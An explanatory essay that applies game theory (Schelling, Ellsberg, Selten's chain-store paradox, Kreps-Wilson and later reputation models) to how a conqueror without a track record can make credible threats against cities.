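# Credible threats by a coercer without a track record

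## What an unknown coercer has to prove

Coercion means getting people to act by threatening them with harm that they can avoid by complying. Conquerors, blackmailers, kidnappers and governments that threaten sanctions all need their victims to believe them. The usual explanation of why people believe a threat is the coercer's track record, meaning past conduct that they can observe and learn from. If an army burned the last town that refused its demands, it will probably burn the next one that does. This explanation doesn't cover a new coercer, who has no past conduct to observe.

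The princes of Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, faced a nearly unknown coercer in the 1230s. The *Novgorod Chronicle*, under the year 1238, records that foreigners called Tartars (the Mongols) entered the land of Ryazan in countless numbers and camped at the river Nukhla. They sent a sorceress and two men to the princes to demand a tenth of everything, including people, horses and even princes. The princes refused, and the Mongols took the city by storm. The Mongols had some track record, since they had defeated other Rus princes in 1223, but that battle on the steppe gave Ryazan little evidence of what happened to a town that paid or to one that refused.

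In a simple hypothetical case, an army that no one has heard of camps outside a city and sends a message telling the citizens to open the gates. The citizens have never seen this army punish or spare anyone.

### Taking and being given

An army can get into a city by brute force or by coercion, a distinction the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or destroys a thing without the other side's consent: soldiers breach the wall, disarm the garrison and carry off the horses. Its success depends on how strong the defenders are, not on what they want. Coercion works through what the defenders want, so it needs people who have something to lose and can still act to avoid losing it.

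Schelling also argues that brute force succeeds when an army uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when the army holds it in reserve, because a threat that has to be carried out has already failed. Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration from the victim. An army can seize a tenth of the horses in Ryazan in one afternoon, but to receive a tenth of everything every year, it needs living people who keep breeding horses and handing them over.

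Brute force and coercion can look the same in their violence. Schelling's example is the American war on the Comanches, where hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force and raiding some villages to make the others behave was coercion. He takes another example from the military historian Lynn Montross. Early in his career, Genghis Khan followed a Mongol creed that the vanquished could never be friends and had to die for the victor's safety. Later he gave his enemies a reason to stop fighting by forcing captives, some of them the defenders' own relatives, to march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first.

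Coercion, unlike brute force, requires room for a bargain. An army that enjoyed the citizens' suffering more than anything they could give it would simply hurt them. To coerce them, the army has to prefer an open gate to a burned city, and the citizens have to mind opening the gate less than they mind the burning. They also have to believe that opening it will save them. Schelling quotes instructions that the Persians, in Herodotus's account, gave to envoys sent to some Ionian Greek cities. The envoys were to promise that cities that abandoned their allies would suffer nothing, and that their houses and temples would be left standing. If a city still insisted on fighting, they were to describe the slavery, castration, deportation and confiscation that would follow defeat. The threat would have had little point without the promise, since people who expect to die whatever they do have no reason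 to comply.

### Why it is harder to make someone act

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the book's second chapter, Schelling divided coercion again. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act, a term he settled on because he found no good English word for it. At the city wall, the citizens practice deterrence when they let the army know that an assault will be bloody. The army practices compellence when it tells them to open the gates, which is harder to do.

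Compelling someone is harder than deterring them partly because the compeller has to move first, while a deterrer can arrange things and wait. Schelling compares deterrence to parking a car across a road, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. To get the parked car moved by threatening to ram it, someone must drive so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving its owner time to pull away. This is why a compellent threat often takes the form of harm that continues until the victim acts, whereas a deterrent threat promises harm if he acts. The coercer must then be able to bear the pressure for as long as it takes to work. A deterrer can threaten something monstrous because, if the threat works, he never has to carry it out. A monstrous compellent threat tends to be unbelievable until the coercer has carried it out and done the damage.

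A siege partly avoids this problem. Schelling observes that a blockade does little damage on the first day and not much more on the second. The eventual damage comes as much from the stubbornness of those inside as from the persistence of those outside, and the blockader never faces a single moment when he has to steel himself. A surrounding army recovers some of a deterrer's advantage because it can sit and wait. But it needs food while it waits, and if the citizens don't know the army, they haven't seen how patient it is either.

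A coercer who demands action has to set a deadline. "If you cross this line we shoot" needs no date, but citizens told to "open the gates" can always wait another day if there is no deadline. The deadline must leave them enough time to comply, but not so much that they have no need to. The demand also needs a clear limit. Any demand to do something raises the question of how much, which a demand to do nothing does not, and "open the gates" sets almost no limit on what the citizens would be giving up. The Mongols' demand for a tenth at least specified an amount.

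Complying with a threat is also conspicuous. A government deterred from invading its neighbor can say it never meant to invade, and no one can prove otherwise. The Soviet Union could not pretend, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that it had been about to take its missiles home anyway. Schelling observes that pressure can therefore make it harder for a government to do what is demanded. American officials in the 1950s would have been glad to be rid of Quemoy, a small island that Chinese Nationalist troops held just off the Communist mainland. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest there but could not leave under duress. When a city opens its gates to a coercer, its neighbors, its own soldiers and whoever hopes to replace its rulers all see it give in.

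Figures on coercion between states suggest that the difficulty is real. Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. This rate is hard to compare with one for deterrence, because nothing visible happens when deterrence succeeds. The 35 percent figure also covers only threats that somebody chose to make, presumably thinking they had a chance, and one of the most frequent makers of such threats is the United States, whose conduct every government has had decades to study. It is therefore a poor guide to how a complete stranger would do, and the stranger's rate would, if anything, probably be lower.

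### Can it, will it, and will it spare us?

Belief in a threat to a city breaks into separate beliefs, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The citizens first ask whether the army can do what it threatens. Its size is a good part of the answer, and they can judge that by counting tents from the wall. The princes of Ryazan presumably did not doubt the size of the army that had arrived. But citizens may still doubt whether an army knows how to take a wall.

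A coercer has to convince its target that it would carry out a threat, as well as that it could. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks unmolested past the London police because he carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the means to make himself deadly give him no protection on their own, and that he is safe because the police believe he would use them. So the citizens also ask whether the army *will* carry out its threat. Credibility in the strict sense is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to do so.

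It is reasonable to doubt that a coercer will carry out a threat, because punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) models coercion as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then accepts the answer or punishes. He notes that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener or is even irrational. A column on the Australian investment site InvestSMART cites the judge Richard Posner's example of a blackmailer who, by publishing the secret, leaves the victim with no reason not to go to the police. The army is in a similar position once the citizens have refused. It would lose men and weeks in an assault, and it could not collect a tenth from a burned city.

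Finally, the army has to convince people that it will spare those who comply, a promise Schelling called assurance. A deterrer can give assurance easily, because each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots makes the promise a little more credible. A compeller who says "give way here and I will not ask again" has no such evidence to offer. Schelling thought assurances of this kind hard to demonstrate in advance, "unless it be through a long past record" of keeping one's word.

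A track record normally answers the second and third questions, about willingness and good faith. It bears on the first as well, since an army that has stormed ten cities can evidently storm cities, but the target can also judge ability from other evidence available on the day. The target mostly has no such evidence of willingness and good faith, because they depend on what the army would choose later, in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The most natural evidence of those choices is what it chose before. A newcomer therefore lacks evidence where the citizens most need it.

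Even an unknown coercer's threat has some credibility, though. The same InvestSMART column remarks that a grandmother who walks into a bank and tries to extort money has already shown herself to be a little out of the ordinary. An army that has marched for months to reach a foreign city has also shown that it is unusual, but a bluffer hoping for an easy surrender would have made the same march.

### How much belief is enough

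The citizens only have to think punishment likely enough that refusing looks worse than giving in, even if they are not sure of it. Ellsberg supplied the tool for working out how likely it has to be.

He developed it for a grimmer problem. In Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which also grew out of his 1959 lectures, Soviet leaders are deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack or wait. Striking first gives them a poor but fairly definite outcome. Waiting gives them peace if the Americans also wait, and something much worse if the Americans strike. So their choice turns on how probable they think an American strike is, and there is one probability at which striking and waiting look equally good. Ellsberg called it the "critical risk." Write v11 for the value of peace, v21 for the value of striking first and v12 for the value of being struck first. The critical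 risk is then

(v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12).

Both parts of the fraction are losses to the leaders compared with peace. The numerator is what they lose by taking the definite option, and the denominator is what they lose if they wait and turn out to be wrong.

The citizens' choice has the same shape. Surrender is their definite option, at least if they trust the army's promise. Refusal is the gamble. Set the value of refusing and getting away with it at 0, let surrender cost s, and let refusal followed by punishment cost L. In Ellsberg's game of resisting and complying, the city's side then looks like this:

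| | The army accepts the answer | The army punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The city refuses | 0 | −L |
| The city opens its gates | −s | a broken promise |

Suppose for now that the army keeps its word, so that the bottom right-hand cell never comes up. If the citizens think the chance of punishment after a refusal is p, then refusing costs them p × L on average, and surrendering costs s. They do at least as well by surrendering when

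p × L ≥ s, that is, when p ≥ s/L.

Citizens surrender if they think the chance of punishment is at least **b = s/L**, the critical risk for this case, where s is the loss from surrendering and L is the loss from punishment. Suppose s = 50 and L = 100, so that losing the city's independence is half as bad as losing the city. Then b = 0.5. Citizens who put the chance of punishment at 40 percent expect to lose 40 by refusing and 50 by surrendering, so they keep the gates shut. At 60 percent, they expect to lose 60 by refusing, so they open the gates. At exactly 50 percent they are indifferent, and we assume they yield.

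These numbers are utilities, not money. Economists use utilities to represent how someone ranks gambles as well as outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and only the ratio matters. The numbers are also the target's own valuations, and Biddle traces several American failures to this point. A coercer may regard its demands as limited when the target does not, as happened with North Vietnam in the 1960s. In the terms used here, the coercer thought s was small when the target knew it was large.

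Several of Schelling's observations can be stated in terms of b. The humiliation of yielding in public is part of s. If it adds 20 to s, b rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and citizens who put the chance of punishment at 60 percent will no longer let the army in. A modest demand lowers b. If giving up a tenth of everything makes s only 10, b is 0.1, and even a fairly doubtful threat will work. When s equals L, b is 1, and only citizens who are certain of punishment will yield. When s is larger than L, no threat works, however firmly the citizens believe it, because yielding is worse for them than being punished, which leaves no room for the bargain that coercion needs.

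Threatening something worse lowers b, but it can also lower p. With L at 200 and s still at 50, b falls to 0.25. Schelling suggests that tanks sent against rioters may lack credibility because they threaten too much, and a punishment that would ruin the punisher has the same weakness. The coercer gains only if L rises proportionally faster than p falls.

The probability p is the chance that the army can punish the citizens multiplied by the chance that it would do so if it could. If the citizens think there is an 80 percent chance that the army can take the wall, then with b = 0.5 they will surrender only if they also think it at least 62.5 percent likely that an army able to punish them would do so. If they put its ability below 50 percent, they will not surrender, however willing they think it is. They must also believe the army's promise to spare them if they surrender. Doubt about that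 promise makes surrender risky too and raises the threshold that p must reach, so even a perfectly credible threat can fail.

The formula treats the city as a single decision-maker, but Schelling points out that coercing a government may require some shift of power inside it, as in Japan in 1945. The merchants and the garrison commander probably have different values of s, so it matters who makes the decision. A conqueror also wants the critical risk to be low, whereas Ellsberg wanted it to be high so that no one would launch missiles on a moderate suspicion.

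### Where the belief could come from

The citizens still have to estimate p. If the coercer has a track record, they can use what happened to others, but for a newcomer they need another source. Ellsberg listed four techniques a threatener can use to make a threat plausible even when carrying it out would harm him. He can bind himself irrevocably to carry it out, or put up a forfeit that he loses if he doesn't. He can leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be so, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

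The last two depend heavily on what people already believe about the threatener, but the first two might not. Schelling's standard example of binding oneself is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Anyone who watches the bridge burn can see that the army cannot retreat, without knowing its history. But burning a bridge is better suited to standing firm than to attacking, because an army with no way home can still decide to leave the city alone. Shakespeare's Henry V comes closer to binding himself to an attack outside Harfleur, when he warns the citizens that his soldiers will soon be beyond his command. If that is true, nobody has to decide to sack the town and Henry's own preferences no longer matter, but the citizens have only his word for it.

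A coercer without a track record can create one through a demonstration, a costly act against one target, or in view of it, that is meant to change what others believe. Punishing the first city that refuses may make no sense if the coercer is dealing only with that city, but it may make good sense if twenty more are watching, because they turn a single encounter into a repeated game.

How many demonstrations does a newcomer need before p exceeds b, and what must they show about its willingness and good faith? Could an actor do without them if outsiders could inspect how it works, as they might with an AI system but could not with a khan? The calculation above takes p as given to a single city deciding alone, but other people are usually under threat too. If the next city also keeps its gates shut and the army cannot punish both, p may fall. When can targets refuse together?

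## The chain-store game applied to conquest

The citizens have to judge whether the army would carry out its threat, and economists once asked the same question about chain stores. When a local competitor opens a shop, the chain can cut its prices until the competitor loses money. The price war costs the chain money too, so a single competitor might doubt that it would happen. But a chain with branches in many towns might fight its first competitor to frighten off the rest. In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten described a simple game in which this argument fails.

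Selten's chain has branches in 20 towns, with one potential competitor in each. In Trockel's (1986) retelling, *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, the competitors decide one after another whether to open, and everyone learns of each decision immediately. If a competitor opens, the chain either shares the market peacefully or starts a price war. All the players know the payoffs, reason without mistakes and want only profit. Selten warned in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* that nobody should mistake the story for a model of a real situation.

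The game carries over to cities and a conqueror. Opening a shop becomes refusing to open the gates, staying out becomes surrendering, and the price war becomes a sack. These are Selten's payoffs, as Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists them:

| | City's payoff | Conqueror's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The city surrenders | 1 | 5 |
| The city refuses and the conqueror moves on | 2 | 2 |
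| The city refuses and the conqueror sacks it | 0 | 0 |

Compared with refusing and going unpunished, a city loses 1 by surrendering and 2 by being sacked, so its critical risk b is 0.5. The conqueror loses 2 each time it sacks a city instead of moving on, and gains 3 each time a city surrenders instead of refusing and going unpunished. It cares about its total payoff over all 20 cities.

The comparison is imperfect because a chain store deters its rivals, whereas a conqueror has to compel cities to surrender. The game can represent whatever makes compellence harder only by changing its numbers, for instance by lowering the payoff for surrendering. It also assumes that the conqueror spares cities that surrender, and that the plunder from a city is worth less than the losses from assaulting it. If the plunder were worth more, the cities would have no reason to doubt the threat.

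### Why the conqueror always moves on

The game is easiest to solve from the end. If the 20th city refuses, the conqueror gets 2 points by moving on and 0 by sacking it, and no cities remain to be deterred. So the conqueror moves on, and the 20th city, which can foresee this, refuses. The 19th city knows that the 20th will refuse whatever happens. Sacking the 19th would lose the conqueror 2 points without changing the 20th city's choice, so the conqueror moves on again and the 19th city refuses too. The same argument applies to the 18th city, the 17th, and so on back to the first. All 20 cities refuse, and the conqueror ends with 40 points.

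Game theorists call this backward induction, and in this game it leaves the conqueror no way to build a reputation. Suppose it has sacked the first 19 cities. The 20th still refuses, because it knows that a sack would lower the conqueror's payoff by 2 and gain it nothing. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, observe that the competitors are absolutely confident in their predictions, so repeatedly seeing something they were sure would never happen can't reduce that confidence.

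Selten thought real people would not play this way, and called the conflict a paradox. He expected the chain to fight early on and most competitors to stay out until near the end. Trockel's arithmetic shows why fighting early is tempting. If the conqueror sacks the first seven cities and the next nine then surrender, it has 45 points with four cities left, more than the 40 it would get by never punishing anyone. The eighth city has seen seven sacks that the theory ruled out, so it would be odd for its citizens to keep trusting the theory. Selten concluded that the explanation had to lie in the limits of human rationality.

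### A small doubt about the conqueror

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a much smaller change is enough. They kept the flawless reasoning but made the competitors slightly unsure about the chain. In the conquest version, the cities think there is a small probability that the conqueror is committed, meaning it always punishes refusal. Otherwise it is uncommitted, with the payoffs in the table. Only the conqueror knows which type it is.

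Kreps and Wilson use a scale on which a city gets 0 for surrendering, b for refusing unpunished and b − 1 for refusing and being sacked. The conqueror gets a for a surrender, 0 for leaving a refusal unpunished and −1 for a sack, where a is greater than 1. Selten's payoffs, rescaled this way, give b = 0.5 and a = 1.5. Here too b is the critical risk, since a city that puts the probability of punishment at p expects to gain b − p by refusing.

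Write q for the probability that the cities currently give to the committed type. It starts at the prior and changes only when a city refuses. If a city surrenders, nobody sees what the conqueror would have done, so q stays the same. If a city refuses and the conqueror moves on, it can't be the committed type, so q falls to zero and stays there, and the rest of the game follows Selten's argument. If a city refuses and the conqueror sacks it, Bayes' rule gives

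new q = q / p,

where p is the probability of punishment that the cities expected. It equals q + (1 − q) × r, where r is the probability that an uncommitted conqueror would punish. A sack that everyone expected (p = 1) therefore teaches the cities nothing. A sack that they thought only 40 percent likely multiplies q by 2.5.

Using this rule, we can work backward from the last city to find when each one surrenders. Only a committed conqueror would sack the last city for resisting, so it surrenders if q is above b.

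The second-to-last city has to consider what an uncommitted conqueror would gain by punishing it. Suppose q is below b. If an uncommitted conqueror never punished here, a sack would prove that the conqueror was committed and the last city would surrender, so an uncommitted conqueror would gain by punishing. If it always punished, a sack would leave q unchanged, the last city would refuse anyway and the conqueror would have wasted its soldiers. In equilibrium, it must therefore punish some of the time, just often enough that a sack raises q to exactly b and leaves the last city indifferent. Since new q = q / p, where p is the overall probability of punishment, this requires p = q / b. The second-to-last city surrenders if p is above b, which means q is above b².

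Each earlier city adds another factor of b. With n cities left, counting the one that is deciding, a city surrenders if

q > b^n.

The threshold shrinks quickly as n grows. Kreps and Wilson's example has a prior of 0.1 and b = 0.5. Combining these numbers with Selten's 20 cities gives the following.

| City | Cities left (n) | Threshold 0.5^n | q | Chance of a sack if it refuses | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
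| 1st to 16th | 20 to 5 | 0.031 or less | 0.1 | 100% | surrenders |
| 17th | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 80% | surrenders |
| 18th | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 40% | refuses |
| 19th, after a sack of the 18th | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | indifferent |
| 20th, after a sack of the 19th too | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | indifferent |

The first 17 cities open their gates. The 18th refuses because it thinks a sack is only 40 percent likely. The conqueror has a 10 percent chance of being committed, in which case it will sack the city, and a 90 percent chance of being uncommitted, in which case it will do so with probability 1/3. If the conqueror spares the 18th city, the last two refuse as well. If it sacks the 18th, q, the probability that it is committed, rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the 19th city is indifferent between opening its gates and refusing.

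An indifferent city surrenders with probability 1/a, which is 2/3 here. At this rate, the expected gain from a surrender, two-thirds of 3 points, equals the 2 points the conqueror lost by the sack. An uncommitted conqueror expects 91 points in total, compared with 40 in Selten's game.

### Seventeen surrenders and no sack

A newcomer in this game can make credible threats without first sacking a city. Seventeen cities surrender to a conqueror that has never harmed anyone, even though they think it is 90 percent likely to be a type that loses by sacking them.

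The citizens of the first city surrender because they know that even an uncommitted conqueror would certainly sack the city if they refused. If it moved on instead, it would reveal its type, every later city would refuse, and it would finish with 40 points. If it sacked the city, q would stay at 0.1, the next 16 cities would surrender, and it could expect 86 points. The probability of punishment is therefore 100 percent, although the probability that the conqueror is the committed type is only 10 percent. The threat is believable because other cities are still to come, whereas the track-record explanation depends on how the army treated earlier cities.

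The 17 surrenders don't add to the conqueror's reputation either. The 17th city sees the same 10 percent chance that the conqueror is the committed type as the first city did, because no city has resisted and the conqueror has no record of punishing anyone.

Very little doubt is enough if the series is long. In an example from Kreps and Wilson with b = 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand chance deters the competitors as long as more than ten of them remain. The demand matters as much as the doubt. If surrender is almost as bad as a sack, so that b = 0.9, then 0.9^20 is about 0.12, which is above the prior of 0.1, so the first city refuses even though it thinks a sack is about 74 percent likely. The conqueror would need at least 22 cities to make the first one yield. With b = 0.2, 19 of the 20 cities surrender.

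Kreps and Wilson also had to make an assumption about how cities interpret an unexpected sack. In one of their examples there are two cities, b is 0.5 and the prior is 2/3. The first city refuses, and either type of conqueror spares it. The second city then surrenders, but it would have refused after a sack because it would have taken the sack as a sign of weakness. The tough type here prefers fighting to giving way but isn't bound to fight, so it can hold back if this leads to a better outcome later. Bayes' rule permits these beliefs because it places no restriction on beliefs after events with zero probability. Kreps and Wilson exclude them by requiring that punishing never make a conqueror look weaker. This is sensible, but real citizens might interpret an early massacre as panic.

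### Why some cities refuse anyway

Unknown armies do meet refusals, as the Mongols did at Ryazan. In Kreps and Wilson's basic game, every city has the same critical risk and everyone knows what it is, so all the cities agree about whether to refuse. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, competitors differ in ways that only they know. Some have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if a price war were certain. The equivalent is a city with a critical risk above 1, which no threat can persuade to surrender. The conqueror can't tell in advance which cities are like this.

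They also give a small probability to an incumbent that never fights, which hardly affects the rest of the game but encourages an early test. Suppose the cities think there is a 30 percent chance that a new conqueror never punishes anyone, and that any other conqueror would punish because many cities remain. A city refuses if b exceeds the chance of punishment, here 70 percent, so a city with b = 0.5 surrenders and one with b = 0.8 refuses. If the conqueror sacks the city that refused, the others can rule out the type that never punishes, so the chance of punishment rises to 100 percent and only cities with b above 1 refuse after that. If the conqueror lets the city go, every city refuses from then on.

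In this example the newcomer needs to make one demonstration, prompted by a city with unusually much to lose by surrendering. Historical conquerors often did sack a city early in a campaign, although their reasons varied. The game also suggests that an early sack is weak evidence of anything beyond the conqueror's ability to calculate. Milgrom and Roberts's incumbents differ in how much a price war costs them, and any incumbent that would fight with a few markets left would also fight with many left. A sack with 20 cities left therefore shows only that the conqueror finds punishing a city tolerable when there are 19 others to deter, whereas a sack with two left shows that it hardly minds punishing.

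### How many refusals a punisher can meet

If a conqueror punishes every refusal, for whatever reason, the rule new q = q / p limits how many refusals it can face.

A city refuses only if it thinks p is below b. If the conqueror then sacks it, q is divided by a number smaller than b, so it grows by a factor of more than 1/b. After k sacks, q is more than prior / b^k. But once q itself reaches b, the committed type alone makes punishment likely enough, and cities stop refusing. So for the k-th refusal to happen, prior / b^(k−1) must still be below b, which means that the prior must be below b^k. Taking logarithms, which are negative for numbers below 1, gives

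k < log(prior) / log(b).

With a prior of 0.01 and b = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 6.6, so the conqueror can meet at most six refusals. If each sack only just doubles q, it rises from 1 percent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 percent, which is above the critical risk of 50 percent. The seventh city surrenders. (Cities that refuse when they are exactly indifferent change the count only if the prior is an exact power of b.)

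The limit doesn't depend on how many cities there are, and it grows slowly as the prior shrinks. Milgrom and Roberts calculate it for competitors who all have a critical risk of 0.25 or less. A prior of one in a thousand allows at most four entries, one in a million at most nine, and one in a billion at most 14. They assume that every competitor would stay out if a price war were certain. Targets with b above 1 refuse whatever they believe, so a coercer that meets them has to count them separately.

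Fudenberg and Levine (1989) give the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. If the opponents give some positive probability to a type that always plays the strategy the long-lived player would most like to commit itself to, then a patient enough player gets nearly what it would get by committing to that strategy openly. This holds in any Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. With 1,000 of Selten's cities, a conqueror that suffers six refusals and collects 994 surrenders averages 4.97 points per city out of a possible 5. With 20 cities it gets at least 70 points in total, still well above 40. If the opponents are certain that no such type exists, Manea notes in *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides,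 a patient player in an endless version of such a game could end up with almost any payoff above a certain minimum.

A real newcomer can rely on this only if the cities agree about how likely the last sack was. If the 18th city thinks any conqueror would have punished the 17th for refusing, it learns little about this conqueror from the sack, although it should then expect to be punished for refusing too.

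Fudenberg and Levine prove their result for games in which both sides move at the same time. It needs changing when one side moves first, because different strategies can then lead to the same observed behavior. After a city surrenders, for example, no one can see whether the conqueror would have punished a refusal. This doesn't hurt the conqueror in the chain-store game, since it wants surrender. It matters more when cities must also believe that the conqueror will spare them if they surrender. If they refuse because they doubt that promise, they see only how the conqueror treats cities that refuse, and one that would have kept its promise every time has no way to show it. Sacking six cities may convince the others that it punishes refusal without making them any surer that surrender is safe.

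### Where the doubt comes from, and how long it must last

If the prior is exactly zero, the game is Selten's. Kreps and Wilson point out that the change is abrupt. As the series grows longer, the conqueror's average payoff per city approaches the full value of a surrender for any prior above zero, but only the value of moving on for a prior of zero. In a short series of n cities, the first city surrenders only if the prior is above b^n. For an army with two cities in reach and b = 0.5, that threshold is 0.25.

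Citizens have several reasons not to put the prior at zero. Milgrom and Roberts mention that the incumbent may be playing a larger game that the entrants can't see, that it may have committed in advance, and that a firm is a group of people whose joint decisions need not maximize anything. All three apply to an army from far away. Its commander may have orders from a distant ruler, and the officers who want plunder may outvote those who want tribute.

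A threat can work even when both cities know that the conqueror is reluctant, if the conqueror doubts that the second city knows. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with three equally likely situations. The conqueror always punishes in one and is reluctant in the other two. The first city always knows which situation it is in. The second city knows the truth in one of the reluctant situations, but in the other it can't rule out that the conqueror always punishes. A reluctant conqueror doesn't know which of these two situations holds. Sacking the first city lowers the conqueror's payoff by 0.2, but half the time it makes the second city surrender, which raises the payoff by 1. The average net gain is 0.3, so the conqueror would sack the first city, and the first city surrenders even though it knows the conqueror is reluctant. Selten's argument requires that everyone knows the truth, that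 everyone knows the others know it, and so on without end.

Rosenthal gets a similar result without a committed type. His players treat one another's later moves as uncertain, and expect mistakes to be more common when little is at stake. If the 20th city thinks there is some chance that the conqueror will sack it against its own interest, refusing is worth a little less to the city. The conqueror then has slightly more to gain from sacking the 19th city, so the 19th city thinks a sack is even more likely. The doubts compound back toward the first city, and most cities surrender. Trockel instead has the conqueror choose its response before it knows the city's answer, as a ruler might by giving a general sealed orders. The conqueror's choice to punish refusal and the city's choice to surrender can then be consistent with each other, even when everyone is rational and knows it.

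The cities must also expect many more targets to follow. A conqueror that discounts the future heavily is in the same position as one with few cities left. In Kreps and Wilson's game, an uncommitted conqueror gives up at the first refusal if a payoff from the next city is worth less than 1/(a + 1) of the same payoff now, which is 40 percent with Selten's numbers. Cities then surrender only if q is above b. A newcomer may find it hard to convince anyone that it will stay for a long campaign, since a raiding party and an invading army look alike at first. If the series never ends, backward induction has no last city to start from, but Milgrom and Roberts show that an endless game with no doubt about the incumbent has one equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight every entrant, another in which it never fights, and uncountably many others.

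Each city decides alone in these games. A single opponent who faces the incumbent 20 times behaves just as 20 separate opponents would, as long as its payoffs are known. If the incumbent also suspects that its opponent might be the stubborn kind, both have a reputation to defend. Kreps and Wilson describe the result as a game of chicken, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give way first, and both may lose a good deal before one does. Cities that plan their refusals together create further problems for a conqueror, which can't be everywhere at once.

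### When the cities see only part of the truth

All of these results assume that every city knows exactly what the conqueror did to the earlier ones. A sack does not deter cities that never hear of it, and a conqueror that spared one city can hope that nobody heard. Two models keep the conqueror's responses public but let outsiders observe something else about it imperfectly, with very different effects.

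Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, ask why a committed type would exist. In their model, a conqueror becomes tough by binding itself to a plan it chooses before the campaign starts. The cities see the plan but have a small chance of misunderstanding it. That small chance removes the whole benefit of reputation. Every city refuses, and the conqueror punishes none of them.

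The proof begins with plans that nobody can see. Suppose the tough conqueror had committed to punishing some cities, and consider the last city on its list.

- Every later city refuses, since neither type will punish it. So an uncommitted conqueror has nothing to gain by punishing the last city on the list, and moves on if it refuses.
- Before that point the uncommitted conqueror copies the tough one, because copying makes the last city on the list surrender. The cities therefore learn nothing, and q is still at the prior.
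- The prior is below b, and only the tough type would punish. So the last city on the list refuses after all, and the tough conqueror would have done better to leave it off.

The same argument rules out any list, however short. A slightly imperfect view of the plan doesn't help, because the cities already believe they know what a tough conqueror would choose. If they see something else, they assume they misunderstood, however rarely that happens.

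This result bears on Ellsberg's technique of binding oneself. Taken literally, it implies that citizens who see an army burn the bridge behind it would conclude that they had probably misinterpreted the smoke. It is hard to believe that people hold their theories that firmly. Adolph and Wolfstetter also exclude plans that involve chance, and acknowledge that allowing them might restore the value of commitment in some equilibria. The result still shows that a conqueror thought tough by nature is in a different position from one that has made itself tough, because cities facing the second will ask whether making itself tough was ever in its interest.

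Dilmé and Kolb (2025) study a milder change to the game in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, a working paper from the University of Bonn. The cities see every sack, but they also get new public evidence each period about the conqueror's type. Deserters might talk, or a merchant might report that the commander is desperate to avoid casualties. Each report is unreliable, but over a long campaign they add up. If the conqueror is uncommitted, q tends to drift toward zero even if no city ever refuses. A longer campaign makes a reputation more valuable but also gives the cities more time to learn the conqueror's type.

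Which effect is stronger depends on how much the conqueror loses by sacking a city. Dilmé and Kolb prove that this loss has a threshold. If the loss is at or below the threshold, then in a long enough campaign the early cities surrender however small the prior, as in Kreps and Wilson's game. If it is above the threshold, a conqueror with a low enough prior meets refusal from the first city, no matter how many cities lie ahead. With b = 0.5, a sack can roughly double a low q, and the evidence then lowers it again. The threshold is what the surrenders are worth to the conqueror, on average, before q falls back to the level at which cities resist.

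The threshold remains even if the conqueror is infinitely patient, because patience doesn't make its reputation last longer. The reputation fades faster when the evidence is more revealing. When the evidence is almost conclusive, the cities behave nearly as they would if the conqueror faced only one city, and an uncommitted conqueror wins over only those that already assign the committed type a probability above b.

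## What a first demonstration has to show

In the games above, a conqueror can demonstrate something only by sacking a city that has refused. A real army can also parade its soldiers, burn an empty barn or build a siege tower in full view of the walls, all of which are easier than storming a city. Whether any of these would change the citizens' minds depends on who else might have done the same thing.

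The rule new q = q / p covers only an act that the committed type performs every time. The general version, which also comes from Bayes' rule, uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a committed army would do this) / (chance that an uncommitted army would do it).

Suppose the citizens think there is a one in ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the army outside is committed to punishing refusal. The army then burns a nearby village. If a committed army would certainly do that and an uncommitted one would do it a third of the time, the odds triple to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. If every passing army burns villages, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the citizens have learned nothing about this army's commitment, however frightened they are.

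A demonstration has to be something a bluffer would rarely do, usually because a bluffer would lose too much by doing it. The people the coercer wants to surrender must also hear about it. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* takes an example from the Greek writer Xenophon, whose commander burned some villages to the ground to frighten other tribes. The commander then sent prisoners, who could describe the fire, into the hills to tell the people hiding there that their own villages and crops would burn too unless they came down and submitted.

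The act also has to address what the audience doubts. A siege tower is good evidence that an army can take a wall, but weaker evidence that it would bother to. Even a massacre can be ambiguous. Schelling mentions the slaughter that followed the Crusaders' capture of Jerusalem in 1099, and the military historian Montross's remark that such excesses usually come when soldiers breach a wall after suffering under it for a long time. A neighboring city could conclude that this army punishes resistance, or that nobody controls these soldiers, in which case opening the gates might be no safer than resisting.

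### Sunk costs and tied hands

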